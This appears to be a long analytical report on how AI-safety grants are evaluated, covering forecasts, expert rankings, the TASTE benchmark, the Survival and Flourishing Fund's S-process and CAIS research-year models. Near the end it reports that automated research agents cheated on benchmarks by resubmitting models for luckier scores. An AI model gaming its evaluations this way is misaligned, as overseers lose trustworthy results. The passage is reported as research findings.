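The outcomes are not equally valuable, and the FutureSearch employee who published the table warned that its order did not show which projects were worthier. The gains are in the probability of 18 different outcomes, so a donor who wants to rank the projects by benefit per dollar must first multiply each gain by the value of its outcome. Apart Research beats ControlAI per dollar if its outcome is worth at least 16% more than the parliamentarians' support. ControlAI beats AI Safety Camp if that support is worth more than 6.5 times as much as two adopted camp projects. Someone who thinks legislation is the main hope would readily accept the second condition, but someone who thinks technical research matters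 most might well reject it.

The size of a gain also depends on the threshold the forecaster chooses. Suppose a group's work would receive one official citation on average without a grant and 1.5 with it, and citations arrive independently. The grant then raises the chance of at least two citations by 18 points, from 26% to 44%, but the chance of at least four by only 5 points, from 2% to 7%. PauseAI US, a campaign group, gained 8 points on an outcome that required ten sitting members of Congress to sign its letter. Evitable's outcome required only two politicians or organisations. The choice of outcome probably explains part of the difference between their gains.

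A donor also needs to know about possible harm, which a forecast of uptake can easily miss. FutureSearch acknowledged that when warning signs barely affect the outcome being forecast, its software examines them less thoroughly than a funding decision requires. It advised donors to investigate further before giving, and the table is not a list of recommended grants.

The gains from funding, which a donor would rank by, are the hardest part of the forecasts to test. By 2029 anyone will be able to see which outcomes happened, but not what each project would have done with a different amount of money. The 18 forecasts add up to about 5.9 expected outcomes if the donor gives nothing and 8.5 if the donor pays every request in full, at a cost of $15.8M. If the outcomes are independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about 1.8 either way, so even that much spending might not produce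 a visible difference.

### Six evaluators and nine old grants

A donor who wanted values as well as these probabilities could ask people who know the field. Nuño Sempere, who works on methods for estimating the value of projects, tried this with the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. Some of the grants' results were visible by then. His six evaluators were friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about AI safety. Each spent two to three hours on the task.

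Sempere asked the evaluators how valuable each grant had been relative to the others, counting only what would not have happened without the money. They first compared the grants in pairs, giving a range for how many times as valuable one was as the other, and software converted the answers to a common scale. Then they built a tree of comparisons, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and the reference grants with a larger unit, one year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

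Both methods were supposed to measure the same thing, but in many cases an evaluator's two 90% intervals for the same grant did not overlap. For instance, an evaluator might put a grant between 10 and 100 by one method and between 500 and 1,000 by the other. This is a more basic problem than disagreement between evaluators, because someone whose answer depends on how the question is asked does not yet have an estimate to compare with other people's.

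After looking at both sets of answers, the evaluators gave best guesses of the grants' values, which added up to 100. Many put most of the value in a single grant. One gave 71 points to a grant for GovAI, a group at Oxford that studies the politics of AI, and 21.2 to the next best. The evaluators widely regarded several grants as close to worthless and disagreed about how far grants could have done harm.

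An hour of discussion brought the estimates closer together. For the first grant on the list, one of the six final intervals ended at 54 and another began at 48, so all six overlapped only between those values. The widest ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with nearly any estimate. Sempere took the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy. The evaluators may have learned from one another or given way to social pressure. Sempere had also sent them a briefing that included some of his own opinions, and one commenter thought this made the agreement less reassuring. Sempere suggested that a separate group could check the results by making independent estimates.

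Some of the trouble came from asking for ranges, which evaluators could interpret in different ways. If a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of being worth 100, its expected value is 20. Two evaluators who both believe this might report different ranges, one close to 20 and the other from 0 to 100. A reader of the results argued for asking only for single numbers because they are easier to give and interpret. Sempere preferred ranges because they show how uncertain people are and make it possible to calculate the value of information. Ranges lose these advantages if evaluators interpret them differently, and Sempere was not sure that he had told them which interpretation to use. In one published row, an evaluator's interval ran from 250 to 320 while the same person's median was 35.

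Spelling out the reasoning makes mistakes easier to find but does not remove the difficulty. Sempere also estimated how much GovAI reduces existential risk. He assumed a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it is built in Britain, and a 90% chance that the British builder is DeepMind. He then assumed that GovAI raises the chance of a good result from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three probabilities by this 5-point increase gives 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05, or about 16 basis points. Sempere published half that, 8.1 basis points, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%.

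The last input affects the answer far more than the slip does. Sempere thought a better estimate of the improvement could be anything from under half a percentage point to over five, and half a point gives an answer of 1.6 basis points. A critic added that the calculation left out GovAI's most important effect, bringing more people into the field. Sempere still recommended modelling the path to impact explicitly for important decisions, and using relative values for quick evaluations and for locating disagreements.

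### How often researchers prefer the same proposal

Choosing the better of two proposals is easier than saying how many times better it is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models choose between proposals, by comparing their choices with those of AI safety researchers. Building the test first required finding out how much the researchers agreed with one another.

Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 experiment proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers covering each question. They first scored alone and reported their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had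 not taken part in that discussion.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than one in five. Agreement rose to 83% when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, but this figure is based on very few pairs.

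These figures probably understate how well a fund's assessors would agree. One model wrote all the proposals, and Baig and colleagues filtered out the weaker ones, so the proposals varied much less than those from real applicants. The researchers also worked quickly. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal.

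Recordings of the discussions show where the disagreements came from. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time would have resolved many of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on new models. A further 21% arose because researchers weighted or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently. Those choices are partly value judgements, so more reading would not settle them.

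### How AI models did on the same choices

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers agree with those choices 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% in a stricter comparison, which used only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the choices 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

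Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been more than a one-in-three chance that at least one did as well as Fable 5. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Fable 5 did much better on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It scored 69% on those 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. The models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to concentrate on that. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. A fund that holds an open call mostly compares proposals on different subjects, where Fable 5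 came fairly close to the researchers' 77%. The models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the order of the two proposals was reversed, so anyone using them should run each comparison in both orders.

The comparison between people and models was not quite even, because only the researchers had talked to each other and the test contained only pairs on which a researcher felt sure. Someone raised the first point in the discussion of *TASTE*, and one of its creators agreed that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

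Baig and colleagues suggest in the post announcing *TASTE* that future models could close the gap, citing Fable 5's 69% on proposals that answered different questions. None of the other 18 models scored more than two standard deviations from chance.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

If one of two proposals really is better, then whenever two raters disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. So if two raters agree on a share A of the pairs, their average accuracy must lie between these limits:

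(1 − A) ÷ 2 ≤ average accuracy ≤ (1 + A) ÷ 2

At 53% agreement, the average rater is right at most 76.5% of the time, however experienced the raters are. At 77% agreement, average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. Low agreement therefore proves that raters are often wrong. Raters can also agree on a wrong answer, so high agreement does not prove accuracy, and a model that matched the researchers perfectly would make the same mistakes they do.

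Anything more definite requires an assumption about the raters' errors. If two raters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, each is right with a probability q that satisfies q² + (1 − q)² = A, where A is the rate at which they agree. Agreement of 53% then implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% implies about 87%. But independence is doubtful for researchers who trained in the same programmes and read the same papers. If a whole field overrates a technique, its members will agree about proposals that use it even when they are wrong.

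Low agreement is a good reason to have more people read each application, although extra raters don't correct mistakes they all share. Under the normal model used earlier for crude scores, agreement of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two raters. If their errors are independent, the correlation with true value is 0.31 for one rater's scores and 0.54 for the average of four raters' scores. Funding the top-scoring fifth of applicants then gains 0.43σ over random choice with one rater and 0.76σ with four, where σ is the standard deviation of true value. By this calculation, the Long-Term Future Fund took a considerable risk whenever it relied on a lead assessor's score alone.

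Most other yardsticks researchers have tried for judging proposals also depend on opinion. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 1,099 real research proposals to test whether a model can tell if the method is sound, with labels derived from reviewers' comments. *TastyBench* tests how well models predict the speed at which papers gather citations, a measure its creators suspect is flawed. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far behind on specific approaches. A good idea that everyone had overlooked would score badly on this test, even though a funder looking for neglected work would especially want to find it. FutureSearch's forecasts have a similar weakness, because they reward work that established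 groups are likely to adopt.

Models do better when experiments can test their choices. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments to solve them. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Anthropic found that the best method AI agents developed for reducing deception in models outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. In both cases someone had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, but a funder has to decide which problems to fund. There is still no better standard for judging that decision than the opinions of informed people.

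## Replacing a score with a curve at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also relies on informed opinion, but it asks for more detail than a single score can give. It recommends grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 it recommended $34.33M in grants, including about $29M for AI and about $2.5M for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The people who assess the applications, called recommenders, draw a curve for each applicant showing how the value of the next dollar falls as the grant grows. An algorithm then turns the curves into grants. The fund calls this procedure the S-process, short for "simulation process".

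### From applications to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the central steps, and its rules for 2026 add the first one.

1. Applicants ask for a Speculation Grant, an early payment that trusted individuals chosen by Tallinn or the fund's advisers can approve within weeks. Receiving one guarantees a place in the main round, and over 95% of the applications that recommenders assessed in past rounds had one.
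2. Each recommender enters a marginal value curve for each applicant.
3. The algorithm gives the recommenders turns. On each turn it takes a small sum, which was $1,000 in 2021, and allocates it to the applicant whose next dollar is worth most on that recommender's curve. Money that other recommenders have already allocated counts, so it moves everyone further down the curve.
4. The recommenders look at the provisional grants, vote on which disagreements to discuss, revise their curves and run the algorithm again. They can keep revising until the end of the last meeting.
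5. The funder draws curves too. These give the value of letting each recommender allocate another dollar, and they determine how much money each recommender directs.
6. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

The funder's curves show how much the funder trusts particular recommenders. A funder might expect a recommender's first million dollars to go to excellent projects and the fifth million to only decent ones, and would then spread the money among several recommenders.

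### How much to give as well as whom to fund first

Suppose Ana and Ben are recommenders, and a theory group, a campaign and a fellowship for new researchers each ask for $400,000. The table shows how much each recommender thinks each successive $100,000 is worth, in arbitrary units.

| Slice of funding | Ana: theory group | Ana: campaign | Ana: fellowship | Ben: theory group | Ben: campaign | Ben: fellowship |
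|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ana ranks the theory group first. If she had $400,000 and funded groups in order of rank, the theory group would get all of it, for a total value of 10 + 8 + 5 + 2 = 25. On her curves, though, once the theory group has $200,000, another $100,000 is worth 5 there and 7 at the fellowship, so she should switch. Giving $200,000 to each produces 10 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 31.

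The right split also depends on the budget. With $200,000 Ana should fund only the theory group, and with $600,000 she should give it and the fellowship $300,000 each. Her ranking is the same at any budget, so it doesn't show when she should start funding the fellowship too.

Drawing the curve is harder than giving a score, because the recommender has to judge how much money an applicant could use well. In 2021 the fund's software built each curve from three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. If the curve is a straight line, the grant is

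L × (1 − t ÷ v)

where v is the value of the first dollar, L is the most money the applicant could use, and t is the value of a dollar at the point where funding stops. With v at 10 and t at 5, an applicant who can use $400,000 gets $200,000. An applicant who persuades the recommender that it could use $800,000 gets $400,000, even if its plans for the first $400,000 are identical. Applicants therefore have a good reason to ask for a lot. A recommender who can draw any falling curve can avoid the problem, but only by working out where the most valuable work ends.

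Using a separate curve for each applicant assumes, as ranking by benefit per dollar does, that applicants' benefits are independent. The algorithm cannot detect overlapping benefits, so a recommender has to notice the overlap in the provisional grants and lower one of the curves by hand.

### Backing a champion or taking the average

If Ana and Ben each have $200,000 and take turns allocating it in slices of $100,000, Ana puts both of her slices into the theory group, because its second slice is worth 8 to her and the fellowship's first is worth only 7. Ben puts both of his into the campaign for the same reason, so the fellowship gets nothing, although both of them like it.

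Another method is to average the two sets of curves and allocate the whole $400,000 by the averages. The fellowship's first two slices average 7 and 5.5, and the first slices of the theory group and the campaign average 5 each, so those four slices get the money.

| | Taking turns | Averaging the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Campaign | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Fellowship | $0 | $200,000 |
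| Total value on Ana's curves | 19 | 24 |
| Total value on Ben's curves | 17 | 21 |

Both recommenders prefer the averaged allocation, judged by their own curves. On each turn, a recommender's favourite narrowly beats the fellowship, and neither recommender considers what the other would gain from funding the fellowship. They could get the better result by agreeing to spend one slice each on the fellowship. But to do this in the S-process, they would have to enter curves that exaggerated how much they valued it.

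The fund chose turn-taking knowing that it generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that all of them are excited to fund, as its announcements explain. A reasonable argument for this is that one recommender may know something important that the others have had no chance to learn. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) similarly advises donors to look for good work they know about at first hand, because opportunities that look excellent to everyone probably have funding already.

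Turn-taking also works without a common scale. If Ben multiplied all his numbers by ten, his turns would still go to the same applicants, since only the order of his own values matters. Under a plain average, the same change would alter the grants, giving the campaign and the fellowship $200,000 each and the theory group nothing. The fund weights the curves so that every recommender has equal influence on its average, but its announcements do not give the formula.

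Which method is better depends partly on why recommenders disagree. If they disagree about facts and the funder trusts them equally, the average is a natural estimate of expected value. One recommender's values can decide the result if they are high enough. If Ana thought the theory group ten times as valuable as the table shows, a plain average would give it the whole $400,000. But people seldom use such extreme numbers. None of the recommenders in the 2021 round entered values that differed by orders of magnitude, although the projects' real effects could easily differ that much. When everyone's values fall in a narrow range, averaging gives too little to long shots, and turn-taking partly corrects for this.

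If the recommenders disagree about what matters, there is no true figure for the average to estimate. Suppose Ana mainly wants to prevent human extinction and Ben mainly wants to prevent a few people from gaining too much power. Taking turns lets each of them spend a share of the budget as they see fit, while averaging favours projects that do fairly well on both aims. Choosing between these rules is a value judgement about how far to protect a minority view, so more accurate curves would not settle it.

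Neither rule gives anyone a veto. A recommender who thinks a project is dangerous can refuse to fund it, but a more favourable colleague may fund it anyway. Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant, which the fund marks with an asterisk. In 2025 two grants had asterisks, one of $30,000 to Zig Zag Technology and one of $667,000 to Ovelle Bio. At least two recommenders disendorsed the Ovelle Bio grant, but $108,000 of it still came from the average of all the recommenders' curves, so averaging did not keep out a contested project.

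### Who directed the money in 2025

The fund has used both rules together since 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) added to the human recommenders a synthetic one that allocates money by the average of everyone's curves.

In the same year the fund added two specialised tracks to its Main Track. The Freedom Track is for finding ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track is for finding ways to use AI to help people with little power. Each has its own recommenders, selected by the fund for their focus on those values, according to the fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026). The estimates and results for 2025 come from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

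| Source of recommendation | Recommenders | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $11.78M | $6M–12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $3.29M | $2M–4M | $13.99M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2.26M | $2M–4M | $1.80M |
| Synthetic average | none | $1.69M | not given | $3.58M |
| Total | 12 | $19.01M | $10M–20M | $34.33M |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally spends more than planned. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every general round from the second half of 2022 to 2024 exceeded its estimate, as did the 2025 round, and one round in 2023 distributed $21M against an estimate of $10M. In 2025, the Freedom Track stands out because it directed three and a half times the top of its range, while the Fairness Track directed less than the bottom of its range. On average, each Freedom recommender directed about $4.7M, each Main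 Track recommender $2.5M and each Fairness recommender $0.6M.

The published estimates look like criterion weights, with equal amounts for freedom and fairness, but the results did not follow them. The results also do not show that freedom counted for nearly eight times as much as fairness, because recommenders in every track could fund any eligible application, and many funded applications from outside their own track. Applications aimed at freedom, including those aimed at both values, received a total of $11.82M, so the Freedom recommenders must have directed at least $2.17M to other work. Applications aimed only at fairness received $3.6M, more than three times as much as those aimed only at freedom.

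The fund does not explain the Freedom Track's total. Tallinn may have especially trusted those recommenders' judgement, or they may have found more projects that could use large grants. His curves would show whether trust was the reason, but they are not public.

The grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and FAR AI, a research nonprofit, look like a direct test of whether an organisation gains more from a champion among the evaluators than from a high average rating.

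| Organisation and year | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| MIRI, 2024 | $0 | $54,000 | $0 | $0 | $54,000 |
| FAR AI, 2025 | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| FAR AI, 2024 | $313,000 | $11,000 | $21,000 | $37,000 | $383,000 |

The 2025 figures cannot show whether MIRI had a few passionate supporters and FAR AI had broad but mild support, because each allocation depends on the others. Suppose a synthetic recommender with $300,000 joins Ana and Ben, who still have $200,000 each. It gives everything to the fellowship, even though the average curve is higher for the theory group's first slice (5) than for the fellowship's third (4). The theory group gets nothing from the synthetic recommender because Ana has already paid for the group's best work, and MIRI's zero could have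 the same explanation.

The pattern is unstable. Most of FAR AI's money came from the Main Track in 2024 and from the average in 2025. The budgets and most of the recommenders changed between the two years.

Matching pledges further complicate the comparison. Most of each 2025 grant was a matching pledge, which the organisation receives only if it raises money from other donors. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted this condition, to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. MIRI chose to receive $1 for each outside dollar, so it needed to raise $1.39M to claim its full pledge of $1.39M. FAR AI chose 25 cents per outside dollar, so it needed about $2.9M to claim $719,000. The boost presumably raised FAR AI's curve more, but the fund has not published the size of the boost.

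Also, two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, had a conflict of interest because they lead MIRI. In 2021 recommenders could not fund organisations where they had a conflict. If that rule still applied, only four Main Track recommenders could give MIRI money, and the average may have left out two people who rated it highly.

The synthetic average directed only about a tenth of the total in 2025, so most of the money still followed individual recommenders' curves. Of the 88 grants listed for that year, 57 received nothing from the average, while FAR AI, GovAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism together received 42% of the money it directed. Thirty grants came entirely from one of the four sources.

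### Nine minutes per application

Recommenders have little time to draw good curves. The 2026 round gave each of them over 200 applications and a nominal 30 hours, or nine minutes per application before subtracting time for meetings. The researchers in *TASTE* spent about as long on each proposal, and they agreed with one another barely more often than they would have by chance. Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he has always worked more than the 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt "starved for time". He had to return to every application repeatedly, and he thought the procedure was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, although he remains positive about the process overall.

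Mowshowitz also complains that one curve has to reflect too many considerations. Like a committee score, a low curve does not show whether the recommender expects the project to fail, to do harm or to get its money from another donor, so colleagues have to ask. He sees no way to avoid this without further complicating an already complex procedure.

Predicting what other funders will do is an especially awkward part of choosing a value. In 2025 Mowshowitz gave low priority to training programmes and other indirect work, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them. If everyone reasons this way, nobody funds the training, and if everyone wrongly expects the others to neglect it, training gets too much. The provisional grants help recommenders correct such guesses, but they also let a recommender act strategically by entering a low value for a project that a colleague seems likely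 to fund. Mowshowitz considers the S-process good enough for people to enter their honest opinions, because manipulation would be obvious to the others. This safeguard depends on recommenders having enough time to examine one another's curves.

Mowshowitz also warns donors against thinking only about the next dollar. Suppose a charity has raised $1M, which it could spend on research worth 10 units per $100,000 or on conferences worth 3. If it pays for the research and asks a funder to cover the conferences, its next $100,000 is worth 3. If it spends the money on conferences and then asks for help to save its research, its next $100,000 is worth 10, so the less responsible charity gets the higher curve. Mowshowitz would reduce this incentive by giving some credit for excellent past work and by not requiring groups to prove their cost-effectiveness again every year. A recommender could add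 such credit to a curve, but the curve would then combine a reward for past behaviour with the direct effect of the next dollar.

### What the fund publishes and what it keeps private

The fund publishes more about its results than most grant makers that use committee scores. It lists each organisation's total, how much of it came from each track and from the average, the terms of any matching pledge, and how much the organisation had already received as a Speculation Grant. The 2025 announcement also names nine of the twelve recommenders. The other three chose to remain anonymous.

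The fund does not publish the curves, the reasons for individual grants, the names of unsuccessful applicants or the amounts that each recommender directed. Outsiders therefore cannot run the most informative test of the turn-taking rule, which would be to repeat the 2025 round with averaging instead and see which grants change. Recommenders may publish their own curves if they protect applicants' privacy and their colleagues' anonymity. Mowshowitz has instead published guides for donors, which sort the organisations he favours by how confident he is in them and leave out, without comment, those he thinks would be poor choices.

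According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn, the funder, created the fund largely to take grant decisions out of his own hands, so that people he met would have less reason to ask him for money. He still sets the curves that divide the budget among the recommenders, and in 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts. The published table does not separate any changes he made from the algorithm's results.

### The 2026 rounds

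For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20M and $40M. The Main Round kept its three tracks, with $10M to $20M for the Main Track and $2M to $4M each for Freedom and Fairness. Three new theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, were to get $2M to $4M each. Each theme round has its own recommenders, who see only the applications for that theme, so the curves can't be used to compare a climate project with an AI safety project. The funder makes a value judgement about how much each cause deserves before the recommenders start, and makes it public in the budgets for these rounds.

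The fund expected to announce the Main Round's results in September 2026 and the theme rounds' results by the end of November. It appears to have published neither by early December, so it is not yet known whether the Freedom Track exceeded its budget again.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, applies the S-process to money from several funders. Its first round was expected to distribute about $20M. Funders can choose which evaluators to follow, bring their own, or fund organisations directly. Mowshowitz, who agreed to be an evaluator, expects the platform to ease the time pressure because evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. Turn-taking still works when evaluators skip applications, because they spend nothing on the ones they skip. Averaging the evaluators' curves would require a rule for missing ones. Counting them as zeros would penalise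 specialised projects that few evaluators were competent to judge, while leaving them out would let one enthusiast set the average.

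## Pricing research years and reductions in risk

The curves recommenders draw for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are in arbitrary units, so they don't show how a grant compares with anything outside the round. Two other measures use units that any funder could apply. One is the amount of research a programme produces per dollar, and the other is the number of dollars it takes to remove a basis point of existential risk. Both rest on explicit models, so readers can change the inputs and redo the arithmetic.

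### How the Center for AI Safety counted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and trains newcomers, modelled several programmes for bringing people into the field. The model's unit was the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

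CAIS converted everything else into that unit. A professor's year counts as 10, and a year from an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. An hour spent on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, counts ten times as much as an hour on adversarial robustness. An hour on a topic with little bearing on safety counts as zero. For each participant the total is

scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

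over 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the difference between this total with the programme and without it.

In a simple example from CAIS, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They start research in two years and continue until year 60, and without the programme they would work on something irrelevant. Each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1M.

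That example leaves out the time discount. CAIS treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today, so a year of work that starts t years from now counts as roughly 0.8ᵗ years. With that discount, the programme produces about 2.9 QARYs per $1M instead of 58.

The table shows the estimates, in QARYs per $1M, for four real student programmes as CAIS added each group of adjustments. Atlas was a fellowship for high-school students, and MLSS was a summer course that CAIS itself had run.

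| Adjustments included | Atlas ($9M) | MLSS ($330,000) | University student group ($350,000) | Undergraduate stipends ($50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| + career prospects and type of researcher | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| + ability and relevance of topic | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| + productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

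The four programmes rank in the same order in every row, although the estimates differ by factors of up to 70 between rows. Cost per participant would therefore have been enough to rank them.

### Which assumptions moved the ranking

The order does change with the discount rate. The student group included PhD students, whose research starts sooner, so it comes first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones. CAIS argued for 20% on the grounds that new subfields grow exponentially and early researchers have more influence over them. It acknowledged that others think the best safety work has to wait for more advanced models. At CAIS's rate, a research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, about when an undergraduate might finish a PhD. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, a research year today is worth 0.23 of a research year eight years from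 now. The two views therefore differ by a factor of about 26 on how valuable it is to train an undergraduate relative to helping an established scientist.

Relevance ratings matter just as much. CAIS estimated that a prize competition on trojans had produced 26 QARYs for $65,000. It estimated that a hypothetical prize for research on making AI systems averse to seeking power would produce 490 QARYs for $50,000. CAIS rated the relevance of that topic at 100, compared with 10 for trojans. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from these ratings, which CAIS staff chose and another organisation could reasonably set differently.

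CAIS also compared the student programmes with paying researchers directly. Funding a talented scientist to work on trojans for a year would produce 10 (ability) × 10 (relevance) = 100 QARYs, or 84 after adjusting for time. At a cost of $500,000, that is about 170 QARYs per $1M, more than the student group produces. This result depends on the funder being able to pick someone ten times as able as the average researcher. A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked where the tenfold figure came from, because the ability settings in the published code were all one. At average ability, the scientist would produce 17 QARYs per $1M, less than either MLSS or the student group.

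Programmes for professionals scored far higher. An evening social at a major conference cost $5,200 and produced an estimated 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1M, compared with 3,300 for a workshop. Socials could not absorb $1M at that rate, and CAIS concluded that a funder with a large budget should run several kinds of programme. The workshop's ratio is an average, and the later spending produced less per dollar. CAIS estimated that a $35,000 version would still produce 250 of the $110,000 version's 360 QARYs, so the last $75,000 added 110, or about 1,500 per $1M.

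CAIS prominently acknowledged that many of the inputs were quick guesses by staff and practitioners, and it intended the models to support decisions, not determine them. The choice of unit is a value judgement that is easier to miss. QARYs measure years of research, so they assign no value to a lobbyist's or politician's work and cannot settle Green-Lowe's dispute over whether to fund research or advocacy.

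Comparing QARYs between evaluators is risky too. In the comments on *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a comparison with CAIS's figures assumed that a new researcher does ten years of quality-adjusted, time-discounted research. At a discount of 20% a year, even an endless career that starts today adds up to only about 4.5 years, so a figure of ten requires either a large upward adjustment for quality or a lower discount rate.

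### What a research year is worth now

Many of the undergraduates in these models would still be finishing their PhDs, and AI agents can already do some of the work they were projected to do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open AI models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, testing them on public benchmarks and reading one another's results. On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark they had never seen.

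For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. At those rates, the 2,000 hours in a QARY cost $300,000 for a person and $8,000 for an agent, excluding the chips used to train and test the models. But these hours are not equivalent, because the researchers submitted one idea and could not revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also somewhat overstates the agents' performance. A fairer comparison is the cost of each complete attempt. Five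 agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, and one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200.

This affects CAIS's unit because resistance to jailbreaks is a form of adversarial robustness, the topic that defines a relevance of 1. If agents can do such work cheaply, a human year spent on it adds less than it did in 2023, and the relevance of every other topic needs a new estimate.

The agents needed a benchmark for each problem, and people had chosen these. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to check, and that automated work on these could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Even with clear scores, 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier result. Human work on deciding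 what to measure and checking whether results are real may therefore be worth more than before, since each hour can direct many hours of automated research.

It is unclear which effect is larger, and this matters most for programmes whose benefits come late. If human research stops being useful five years after a programme starts, the undergraduates in CAIS's simple example lose about half their discounted value, and someone who needs eight years to finish a PhD loses all of it. A count of human research years also leaves out computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents an economic model of AI development in which a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, research on new capabilities and safety research.

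### Dollars per basis point

Pricing reductions in risk means nobody has to rate researchers and topics, but someone must estimate the effect on the final outcome. Nuño Sempere, who ran the experiment with six evaluators and nine old grants, proposed price thresholds for these reductions. He wrote them several years ago for SoGive, a charity evaluator, and published them in July 2026 as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*.

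His lowest threshold is the price at which funders should be eager to pay. He estimated that people trying to reduce existential risk had $3B to $15B between them, and that the risk was 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives $6.7B and 14.5%, or 1,450 basis points:

$6.7B ÷ 1,450 basis points ≈ $4.6M per basis point

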